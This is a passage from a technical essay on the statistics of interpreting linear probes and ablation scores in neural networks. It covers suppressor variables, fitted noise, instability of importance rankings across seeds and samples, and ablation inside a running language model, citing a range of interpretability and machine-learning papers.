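If the noise in both dimensions were ten times as strong, zeroing $x_2$ would lower accuracy by 46 points, to 54%. Zeroing $x_1$, the only dimension that contains the label, would lower it by 50 points.

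A probe can also use many dimensions to cancel the noise. Suppose 100 dimensions each equal $n$, and the probe subtracts one hundredth of each from $x_1$. Zeroing one of them leaves 1% of the noise and almost never changes a prediction. Zeroing 50 lowers accuracy to 97.7%, and zeroing all 100 lowers it to 84%. A greedy search that must preserve every prediction would remove these dimensions until removing another would change a prediction, then keep the rest as "essential".

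### Weights and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings face the same problem. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. They distinguish a decoder's weights, which they call a *filter*, from the *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress noise, so a large weight may serve either purpose.

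For a linear probe with output $\hat s = w \cdot x$, this formula converts the weights $w$ into the pattern $a$:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the dimensions. In the cancellation example, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = 1$ and

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

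The weights are equally large, but the pattern correctly places the signal only in $x_1$.

A noise dimension can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The first channel correlates with the label at 0.83, the second at 0.04, and the weighted combination at 0.92. The pattern is again zero for the second channel.

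Weights are proportional to the pattern if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain recordings. Uncorrelated neurons are unlikely in hidden states too, because one can usually predict a neuron's value from the others in its layer.

The difference between class means, one of the seven scores described earlier, is closely related to the pattern. When the two classes are equally common and labelled +1 and −1, this difference is twice the covariance between a dimension and the label, so it is zero for $x_2$.

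But a pattern can also mislead readers about what a probe relies on. If $h = (y, y)$ and the probe uses only the first copy, the pattern is $(1, 1)$, even though zeroing the second copy doesn't change the output. It helps to calculate both the pattern and the effect of ablation. If a linear probe does worse on new data when a dimension is set to its mean, but the dimension's pattern is close to zero, the probe is probably using that dimension to cancel noise. Aviss's 107 dimensions could be checked this way without any training, though the check would be approximate because that probe has two layers.

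### Suppressor variables in attribution

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common attribution methods score one. In their two-feature model, only the first feature depends on the label. The noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier has the weights

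$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weight vector to length 1. The suppressor thus gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. Removing it raises the mean squared error by $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, and shuffling its values between examples raises the error by twice as much. Shuffling is a form of resampling, so it inserts misleading values too.

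Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues studied gave the suppressor some importance. They count this as a failure because their definition requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also treats such scores as false positives.

The ablation score still correctly shows what the probe relies on, but it is not evidence of where the label is stored. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut and might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world may have no effect on the target.

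Suppressors need not look like noise to a person. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) says that parts of a photograph's background that capture the lighting could be suppressors, since a classifier can use them to correct for the lighting. Similarly, a probe could use a hidden dimension that tracks the length of a question to correct for length.

### Fitting chance patterns

Aviss's probe has 5,376 inputs and 357 training examples. To see what that ratio allows, suppose that every dimension is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that coin flips decide the labels. A simple probe gives dimension $i$ the weight

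$$w_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, x_{k,i}$$

where $N = 357$ is the number of training examples, $y_k$ is the label of example $k$ (+1 or −1) and $x_{k,i}$ is the value of dimension $i$ in that example. The weights are small, typically about $1/\sqrt{357} \approx 0.05$, because any match between a dimension and the labels is luck.

On the training examples, chance correlations between the noise dimensions and the labels add up. Each dimension moves the sum towards the correct label by $1/N$ on average, so together they move it by $5{,}376/357 \approx 15$. The random variation is only about $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, so the sum almost always has the correct sign. On new examples, the average shift is zero.

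| Dimensions kept | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,376 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 107 with the largest weights | 93% | 50% |
| 107 chosen at random | 71% | 50% |

The 107 largest weights belong to the dimensions that happened to match the training labels best. Keeping only these 2% of the dimensions preserves most of the training accuracy, even though none of them has any real relation to the labels. Greedy pruning could probably find an even better set, since it tests each removal on the examples.

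These figures are a reason to discount a small sufficient set when the same examples are used to train the probe, rank the dimensions and test the result. They are not estimates for Aviss's probe, because its inputs are correlated and it did better than Aviss's chance rate on held-out questions.

### Why fitted noise can be harmless until someone removes part of it

A model that fits noise in its training data can still predict well. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) explain how extra features absorb the noise. They study linear models that fit all $N$ training examples exactly, including random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. Many sets of weights do this when there are $d > N$ features, so they choose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

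In the clearest example, the features are waves of different frequencies and the training points are evenly spaced. Each slow wave has faster ones, called *aliases*, that take the same values at every training point. With $d$ features and $N$ training points, the waves fall into groups of $d/N$ that are identical on the training data. The smallest-weights solution divides the weight equally within each group. With ten waves in a group, a weight of 1 becomes ten weights of 0.1. The sum at the training points is unchanged, but the squared weights add up to 0.1 instead of 1.

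Between the training points, the waves differ and their contributions partly cancel. The expected error from fitting the noise falls from $\sigma^2$ to

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{N}{d}$$

With 357 examples and 5,376 features, that would be 6.6% of the noise variance.

A wave that carries real signal, with a true weight of 1, also ends up with 0.1, and the rest "bleeds" into its aliases. A signal keeps most of its weight if its feature varies much more than the others. If the feature's scale is ten times that of each of its nine aliases, the signal keeps $100/(100+9) = 92\%$ of its weight.

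Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, give a more general condition. Fitted noise does little harm only if the data vary slightly in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, and these directions far outnumber the examples. One of their measures for counting such directions is

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

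where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. If 5,000 directions have equal variance, $R$ is 5,000. If each has half the variance of the one before, $R$ is about 3, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't settle whether the condition holds.

The theory also has a narrow scope. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that harmless overfitting shouldn't be expected in linear regression generally, because overfitting usually does harm when the true relationship doesn't fit the assumed linear model. Aviss's probe is a two-layer classifier trained with a different loss, so these results suggest a mechanism but don't guarantee that it applies to the probe.

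They also assume that every feature is present. Fitted noise can be harmless when its contributions cancel, but removing part of a group can upset that balance. Suppose 5,000 dimensions have a mean of 1, and a probe gives half of them a weight of 0.01 and the other half −0.01, so their average contributions cancel. Zeroing 1,000 random dimensions typically shifts the output by about 0.3, but zeroing 1,000 with positive weights lowers it by 10 on average. A ranking by absolute weight ignores sign, so pruning by it can remove more weights of one sign than the other.

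Aviss's 64-neuron probe halts when its output is above −0.85, and its average output for "must halt" states is 3.66. Lowering every output by about 4.5 would put the average "must halt" state below the threshold. Aviss attributes the fall at $K = 1{,}500$ to such a shift.

Refitting the probe removes the shift but can hide overfitting. If any 5,000 of the 5,376 dimensions were deleted, a new linear probe on the remaining 376 could generally still get all 357 training labels right, because it would have more inputs than examples. So if the frozen probe's accuracy drops sharply but the refitted probe's training accuracy does not, the refitted probe may only have fitted new noise. Testing it on held-out data would distinguish this from the case where both the deleted and the remaining dimensions store the label.

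### A rank sweep with wrong labels

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how extra directions affect probes trained on partly wrong labels. They trained linear probes on hidden states from three frozen image networks to sort 5,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. In some runs, they changed 20% or 40% of the training labels to a wrong class. The test labels were always correct.

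They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most and orders them by variance, without using the labels. They trained a new probe on only the first few directions, then repeated this with more directions until they had included all of them. The table gives accuracies on test images.

| Network | Directions | Correct labels, all directions | 40% wrong, all directions | 40% wrong, best number of directions |
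|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% (about 40) |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% (about 60) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% (about 60) |

With correct labels, using all or nearly all of the directions worked best. With wrong labels, the low-variance directions mostly helped the probe fit the errors. For ResNet-18, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21.7 points with all directions and 4.1 with 40. The first 40 directions contained at least 98.5% of the measured difference between class averages in all three networks, so dropping the rest did little harm.

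These probes had more training examples than inputs, so the theory gives no reason to expect the fitted noise to be harmless. Part of the gain also comes simply from having fewer inputs. Random projections, which mix all the directions into fewer inputs, gave roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement.

Keeping the low-variance directions didn't hurt accuracy when the penalty on the probe's squared weights was tuned. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images and used them to choose either the number of directions or the strength of this penalty. For EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, choosing the number of directions gave 84.1% accuracy, while keeping all 1,280 and choosing the penalty gave 85.9%. The tuned penalty also gave higher accuracy in the other five settings. A rise in accuracy after removing directions therefore doesn't prove that those directions contain only noise,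 because a better-trained probe may be able to keep them without losing accuracy.

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 20% of labels wrong, using all directions was still best, and with 60% wrong, using fewer gained at most 4.3 points. These experiments all used image networks and artificial label errors, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

### Checks and their limits

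A random-label control measures how much a procedure can achieve by chance. The permutation test suggested earlier for the halting probe could include the ranking and pruning. If probes trained on shuffled labels also shrank to about 107 dimensions, the small size of the original set would not be evidence of a real feature. But the control doesn't measure how much of the original probe's performance comes from chance patterns. It also can't detect cancellation, because shuffled labels leave no signal to remove noise from.

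Another check is to add dimensions that are known to be noise and see how high they rank. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) did this in *ChaosMining* with the inputs of several kinds of network. In one test, each recording had ten audio channels, with the spoken word that the network had to recognise in the first and random noise in the other nine. In an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence step by step), ablation picked the right channel about 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the gradient.

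Even known noise can be hard to separate from signal. Shi and colleagues placed a small picture on a photograph of flowers and measured how well the highest-scoring pixels matched the small picture's location, with 1 as a perfect match. In a ResNet-50, ablation scored 0.86 and the gradient 0.76 when the picture was always in the centre. When its position varied, ablation scored 0.42 and the gradient 0.68.

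For a hidden state, one could add copies of real dimensions with their values shuffled across examples, then retrain the probe. If a real dimension ranks below many of these copies, its rank is no evidence that it matters. But shuffling destroys the copies' correlations with other dimensions, so they can't act as suppressors.

Testing on held-out data can reveal that a probe relies on chance patterns, provided that the ranking and pruning didn't use that data either. A probe that cancels noise passes this test because the noise in new examples is correlated in the same way. It may still fail in a setting where that correlation changes. If $x_2$ were uncorrelated with the noise in $x_1$ but varied as much as before, the probe $x_1 - x_2$ would be 76% accurate, compared with 84% for $x_1$ alone.

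A penalty on the weights reduces both forms of noise absorption, but at a cost. Take the cancellation example and choose the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s - w \cdot x)^2\right] + \lambda\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the best weights are 0.4 and −0.2. The probe cancels only half of the noise, and its accuracy is 97.7% instead of 100%. Zeroing $x_2$ still lowers accuracy by about 14 points. A stronger penalty would reduce this dependence further, but accuracy would fall toward 84%.

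Refitting only the bias keeps the original weights and adjusts a single number, the threshold, so there is very little room to fit new noise, especially if the adjustment uses separate data. It reverses the damage from a constant offset but not from lost cancellation, because zero is already the best threshold for $s + n$. Comparing accuracy before and after the adjustment therefore distinguishes a shifted threshold from a loss of information about the label or the noise.

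The check is less conclusive for a two-layer probe like Aviss's, because zeroing inputs shifts the sum inside each internal neuron before the nonlinear step, and changing the final threshold can't fully undo that. Replacing the removed inputs with their means keeps the average of every internal sum the same.

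## Why importance rankings change from run to run

Two equally accurate probes can rank the same dimensions differently. One reason is that probes fit noise, and each new sample contains new chance patterns. But rankings also change among dimensions that carry real information about the label.

### Identical dimensions

Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 always have the same value $x$. The label is the sign of $x$, and both signs are equally common. A linear probe gives the two dimensions the weights $a$ and $1-a$, so its result is

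$$a x + (1-a)x = x$$

Every value of $a$ gives the same predictions on every input, so no amount of data can determine which value is right. But a ranking by absolute weight puts dimension 1 first if $a$ is above 0.5 and dimension 2 first if it is below.

The ablation scores depend on $a$ too. Zeroing dimension 1 leaves $(1-a)x$, and zeroing dimension 2 leaves $ax$.

| $a$ | Accuracy without dimension 1 | Accuracy without dimension 2 | Accuracy without both |
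|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When $a$ is 0.5 or 0.9, removing either copy does no harm, but removing both destroys the result. When $a$ is 1, dimension 1 looks essential. When $a$ is 1.5, removing dimension 1 reverses every prediction.

A penalty on the weights can determine $a$. The L1 penalty adds $|a| + |1-a|$ to the loss. This equals 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1 and is larger elsewhere, so it rules out values outside that range but doesn't favor any value within it. The L2 penalty adds $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0.5$, so it gives both copies the same weight.

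Real dimensions are rarely exact copies of each other, and small differences strongly affect the weights under an L1 penalty. If the values of dimension 2 are 1% larger, dimension 2 needs a slightly smaller weight to produce the same result, so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on it. If they are 1% smaller, all the weight goes to dimension 1. With the 1% larger values, the L2 penalty gives dimensions 1 and 2 weights of about 0.495 and 0.500, which are still nearly equal.

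An L1 ranking tends to put one copy near the top and the other at the bottom, and a new sample can swap them. An L2 ranking is more stable but understates the importance of both copies. For example, a third dimension with a weight of 0.8 and the same spread would rank above each copy, even though the two copies together contribute more.

### Random starting weights

Without a penalty, the starting weights decide the order. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two copies and $s$ the probe's sum. The gradients of the loss are

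$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,x = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}$$

Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.03 and −0.02 and training brings their total to 1, they end at 0.525 and 0.475. With another random seed, the second weight can start larger and therefore end larger.

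Rankings can change between runs even without exact copies among the inputs, if a probe has more inputs than training examples. With 5,376 dimensions and 357 examples, a linear probe's weights can change in at least 5,019 independent directions without changing its output on any training example. Plain gradient descent never moves the weights in those directions, so their components there keep the values set by the random seed. Aviss ranked dimensions by the weights of a probe trained from one seed without a penalty, so part of that ranking may reflect the starting weights.

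Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, show how much the random seed can change a feature ranking even when accuracy hardly changes. Their artificial dataset has ten features, three of which matter. In 45% of the examples, feature 6 is close to −10 and the label is nearly always 1. In another 35%, feature 1 is close to 10 and the label is nearly always 0. In the rest, the label depends on feature 2. They treated 6, 1, 2 as the correct ranking and ran each method with ten seeds.

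Gradient-based saliency maps gave this order in five of the ten runs. TabNet and Invase, two networks that learn which features to select, gave it in four runs and three runs respectively. Within each method, test accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between runs. The TabNet run with the highest accuracy, 99.99%, ranked feature 3, which is pure noise, above feature 2.

Many of the other errors only swapped features 1 and 6. In the 80% of examples where one of them is shifted, either feature is enough to separate the two labels, so they are close substitutes. When a run ranks feature 1 first, the ranking may be correct because that run's network relies more on feature 1.

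*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) found similar changes with real measurements. "Multi-omics" data combine measurements of several kinds of molecules, here proteins, lipids and metabolites from human lung cells. The networks had to distinguish influenza-infected cells from uninfected ones. One part of each network processed the metabolites, another processed the proteins, and a final part combined the results. The study ranked the molecules with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

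The ten networks trained for each setting differed only in their starting weights and in dropout, because every training step used all the data. Even the molecules with the best average ranks, out of 351, ranged from the top 1% to the middle across runs. Others usually ranked very low but occasionally came near the top. Someone who trained a single network could easily have picked one of these as a promising discovery.

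Claborne and colleagues also added 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 noise features to the 138 metabolites. They compared the rankings of the original features with weighted Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. Agreement stayed fairly high but fell as they added more noise features. They suspect that more noise features give a network more chances to find one that happens to reduce the training error.

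Resizing the network's layers to match the added noise did not reliably help. When the protein part started with 128 units per layer, resizing made the rankings more stable but lowered test performance. When it started with 512, the rankings were more stable if the layer sizes stayed fixed. The dataset had only 60 samples, so larger studies may find less variation.

### Finite samples and near-ties

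An ablation score is an average over inputs, so it can change with the inputs even if the probe stays the same. Suppose ablating dimension 1 spoils the predictions for 10% of all possible inputs, and ablating dimension 2 spoils 8%, independently of the first. In a sample of 100 inputs, dimension 2 looks more important about 27% of the time, and the two tie about 9% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the order is wrong about 5% of the time. If hundreds of dimensions have scores this close together, almost any sample will put some of them in the wrong order.

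*RACE* (2026) tests how sample size affects which neurons are selected in a version of the Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters. It compares the neurons selected with 378 programming problems to those selected with subsets of these problems, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. With 100 problems, the index for the top 1% of neurons was 0.82 in the feedforward layers and 0.93 in the attention layers. With 200 or more, it was above 0.89 in the feedforward layers and above 0.94 in the attention layers. Two separate samples of 100 would probably agree less, because each subset here is part of the full set it is compared with.

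Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace the problem to variation between individual inputs. They calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on sentences from the indirect-object task. A connection's effect varied widely from one sentence to the next, so its average over a limited sample is uncertain. Choosing a circuit can amplify this uncertainty, because a small change in a score near the cutoff can add or remove a whole connection.

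Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the variation between samples from the variation caused by rephrasing the prompts. They attribute the latter to different templates activating different circuits. Even a precise ranking from thousands of prompts with one template may therefore not apply to prompts with a different template.

### Coarse scores

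Some ties come from the performance measure. Aviss counts correct answers among 121 solvable questions, so the score has at most 122 possible values. Ranking all 5,376 dimensions by how much ablating each one changed this score would put at least 44 dimensions on each value, on average. Thousands would probably tie at zero change. The program would have to break these ties by some other rule, perhaps position in the hidden state, and that rule would decide most of the ranking.

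Whole-question accuracy also misrepresents the size of an effect. Zeroing one dimension might shift the probe's output on hundreds of hidden states without moving any of them across the threshold, and that dimension would score zero. Another dimension would score one question if zeroing it caused a tiny shift that changed the answer on a state already close to the threshold.

Loss and the probe's predicted probability can capture shifts that coarser measures miss, so ranking features by either one removes most exact ties. This doesn't make the remaining differences reliable, because a difference in the fourth decimal place can easily reverse in a new sample.

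### Measuring agreement between rankings

*Spearman correlation* compares two complete rankings. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of dimension $i$. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones.

*Top-k overlap* counts the dimensions that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings. Each of the $k$ dimensions in one random list has a probability of $k/D$ of appearing in the other, where $D$ is the total number of dimensions. The expected overlap is therefore

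$$k\cdot\frac{k}{D} = \frac{k^2}{D}, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad \frac{100^2}{768} \approx 13$$

Antverg and Belinkov found 70 shared dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish and French, far more than the 7 to 19 that lists of this size usually share by chance. For two random sets of 107 out of 5,376, the expected overlap is only 2.

Two rankings can have a high Spearman correlation and still share none of their top dimensions. For example, if two rankings of 768 dimensions differ only in that the top 100 are in reverse order, their correlation is 0.996, but their top-10 lists have nothing in common. Researchers who care about a short list should therefore report the overlap at that length, along with the overlap expected by chance.

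A rank correlation also means little when it compares only a few items. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares four variants of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and evaluated the resulting SAEs with 34 benchmark scores. For each score, Chanin ranked the four variants separately for each seed and averaged the Spearman correlations between seeds.

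Four items have only 24 possible orders, which give 11 possible correlations. In this design, random rankings would produce a negative average correlation about 55% of the time and an average below −0.33 about 27% of the time. Chanin therefore does not treat the negative averages as real disagreement. Similar caution applies to high correlations, because two random orders of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

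This caution also applies to another of Chanin's results. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with the true quality of the SAEs in one artificial setting and −0.10 in another. Chanin considers the difference too large to be noise from the choice of test tasks. But each correlation is based on only five trained SAEs, and random orderings of five items reach 0.90 or more about 4% of the time.

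### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Individual features that change between seeds may still describe the same part of the hidden state. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on hidden states from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and could use 64 at a time. The SAEs received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

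Two features from different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features were "stable", with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were "unstable", with a match in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

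The unstable features mattered less individually than stable ones. Because unstable features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the rebuilt hidden states and to GPT-2's next-word predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the features span. The main directions from one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The two sets of unstable features therefore spanned much the same subspace, even though the individual features differed.

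For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so different SAEs can choose different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 100 true features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. The learned features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

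The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than in the artificial case. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the full hidden state, so two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Averaging over seeds

Averaging over many seeds reduces the influence of any one set of starting weights. If two dimensions are identical, their average weights approach 0.5 each, so the arbitrary order disappears.

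Uçar and Hajiramezanali average the parameters of several small networks that assign importance to features. When they averaged ten networks, features 6, 1 and 2 ranked in the expected order in all ten repetitions, but fourth place varied between features 5 and 9, which carry no information. The method worked less well with deeper networks. When features are strongly correlated, they recommend using it only to select features, not to rank them.

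Repeated runs also show how large a difference must be to deserve attention. Chanin gives a threshold for comparing two benchmark scores that also works for importance scores, if their variation between runs is roughly normal. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs, and suppose each score is an average over $S$ runs. The difference should exceed

$$t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ corrects for estimating $s$ from few runs. For single runs, with $s$ estimated from five, this is $3.93s$. For averages over three runs, the formula gives about $2.3s$. Chanin's text says $1.6s$, which appears to leave out the correction.

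An average ranking across seeds describes a training procedure and may not describe any particular probe. If a model uses one frozen probe, as in Aviss's case, retraining with other seeds doesn't change which dimensions that probe relies on.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing one:

1. Draw as many examples as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
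2. Calculate all the importance scores again.
3. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each dimension's scores or ranks.

Méloux and colleagues used 100 resampled datasets for each task and recommend making such checks routine. If the probe stays frozen, the interval reflects only variation from the choice of test inputs. Retraining the probe on each new sample adds variation from the training data, and changing the seed each time adds variation from the starting weights.

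When examples are related, a bootstrap should resample them as a group. Aviss's 357 hidden states come from 121 questions, so each draw should take a whole question. Drawing individual states would treat several states from one question as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow. A bootstrap also cannot include prompt templates missing from the original sample.

### Selection frequencies

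A simpler approach is to repeat the selection and count how often each dimension is selected. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of two protein language models, keeps only components found with at least four of five seeds. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one run on ESM-3, 3,394 met this standard, as did 3,510 of 19,233 on ESM-C. Attention heads were selected more consistently.

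A rule that keeps only the dimensions selected in at least four of five runs can discard necessary information when dimensions are duplicated. Suppose two dimensions are identical, and each run needs one of them and picks either with equal probability. The probability that one of the two is selected in at least four runs is 37.5%. In the other 62.5% of cases, the rule drops both, even though every run selected one of them.

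### Scoring groups and subspaces

Scoring the two copies as a group avoids this problem. Their combined weight is $a + (1-a) = 1$ for every $a$, and ablating both always destroys the result. Researchers can form such groups from highly correlated dimensions before calculating any scores. However, the group score doesn't show which copy a particular probe uses, and a low correlation threshold can put dimensions with different roles in the same group.

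When many dimensions overlap only partly, researchers can compare subspaces instead of individual dimensions, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible features to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as an ordinary one, and more of its features reappeared across seeds. This method requires training several SAEs first.

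### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

As Chanin points out, an arbitrary but repeatable measure can pass tests of reliability. For example, a program that ranks dimensions by their position in the hidden state gives the same order every time, but that order contains no information about importance.

L2X, a fourth method that Uçar and Hajiramezanali tested, ranked the important features 1, 2, 6 in eight of its ten runs. Feature 6 should have ranked first, because it determines the label for the largest share of examples. Averaging those eight runs would have kept the wrong order and made it look more certain.

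Targeted Probe Perturbation, one of Chanin's benchmarks, zeroes the SAE features that matter most to a probe for one class, then compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other classes. With 500 features zeroed, its rankings of the four SAE variants had an average correlation of 0.87 between seeds. But the score fell as the SAEs trained, which would make a barely trained SAE look better than a finished one.

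An ablation method can produce the same error in every run. For instance, zero ablation can rank the constant dimension from the earlier offset example first in every bootstrap sample. Drawing more samples does not reveal this error, but switching to mean ablation does.

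## From a probe's inputs to the network's output

Aviss zeroed a probe's inputs but left the language model intact, so the experiment didn't test whether the model needs those 107 dimensions to answer a question. To test that, a researcher would have to replace the values inside the running model and let its remaining layers compute from the changed hidden state.

### Ablation in a running network

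The procedure takes five steps:

1. Run the intact network on an input and record the output.
2. Choose a layer, one or more token positions, and the dimensions to ablate.
3. Run the network again on the same input and replace the chosen values when the computation reaches that layer.
4. Let the later layers compute from the changed hidden state, with all weights frozen.
5. Compare the new output with the recorded one, and average the difference over many inputs.

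A researcher who ablates a dimension in a transformer has to choose which token positions to ablate it at, a choice that doesn't arise for a probe that reads a single token. The transformer has a separate hidden state at every token, and attention in later layers copies information between them. If the researcher ablates the dimension only at the last token, later layers may still get the same information from an earlier token.

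The output consists of *logits*, the raw scores a language model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the right answer is "True" and only "True" and "False" have any real chance of being chosen.

| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of "True" and "False" | 4.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.8 |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "True" | 82% | 55% |
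| Loss | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Answer | True | True |

The effect shows up in the logit difference and the loss but not in accuracy. However, the logit difference compares only the two answer tokens. If the ablation makes the model prefer a third word, the difference can stay at 1.5 while the loss rises sharply, so it helps to check that the model still gives one of the expected answers.

### What a probe reads and what a model uses

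A probe and the later layers can read different copies of the same information, as in the earlier example $h = (y, y)$, so a dimension can matter to one but not the other. Antverg and Belinkov found a milder mismatch for grammatical attributes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements, instructed it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their linear probe reads the hidden state of layer 20 at the prompt's last token and separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

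They ablated the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single dimensions. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any one input. To ablate a set $S$ of features, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 of them in five ways:

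- Probe-aligned features have the largest $\lvert w\cdot d_i\rvert$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector.
- Gradient features have the largest average $\lvert\partial M/\partial f_i\rvert$, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".
- Shared features rank high on both of these lists.
- Mask features come from a learned sparse mask. Training gives each feature a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 so that $\sum_i a_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ reproduces the probe's output, with a penalty on the total weight. The set consists of the 16 features with the largest weights.
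- Random features serve as the control.

The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements each. The model always answered "True" or "False".

| Ablated features | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Probe-aligned | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the probe-aligned features changed the probe's output more than three times as much as ablating the shared ones, but flipped only half as many answers. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain this, because ablating the shared features removed less of the hidden state's length (5.7%, against 13.9% for the probe-aligned features). Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the model's answers, and the weakness is in using alignment to choose features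 within it.

Tiwari and colleagues write that changes in the probe's output run opposite to changes in behaviour. That is true between the shared set and the probe-aligned set, but the mask features had the largest effect on both the probe's output and behaviour. A simpler explanation for the mask's success is that it takes activation into account. A feature can align closely with the probe but be inactive on these prompts, and subtracting its contribution then does nothing.

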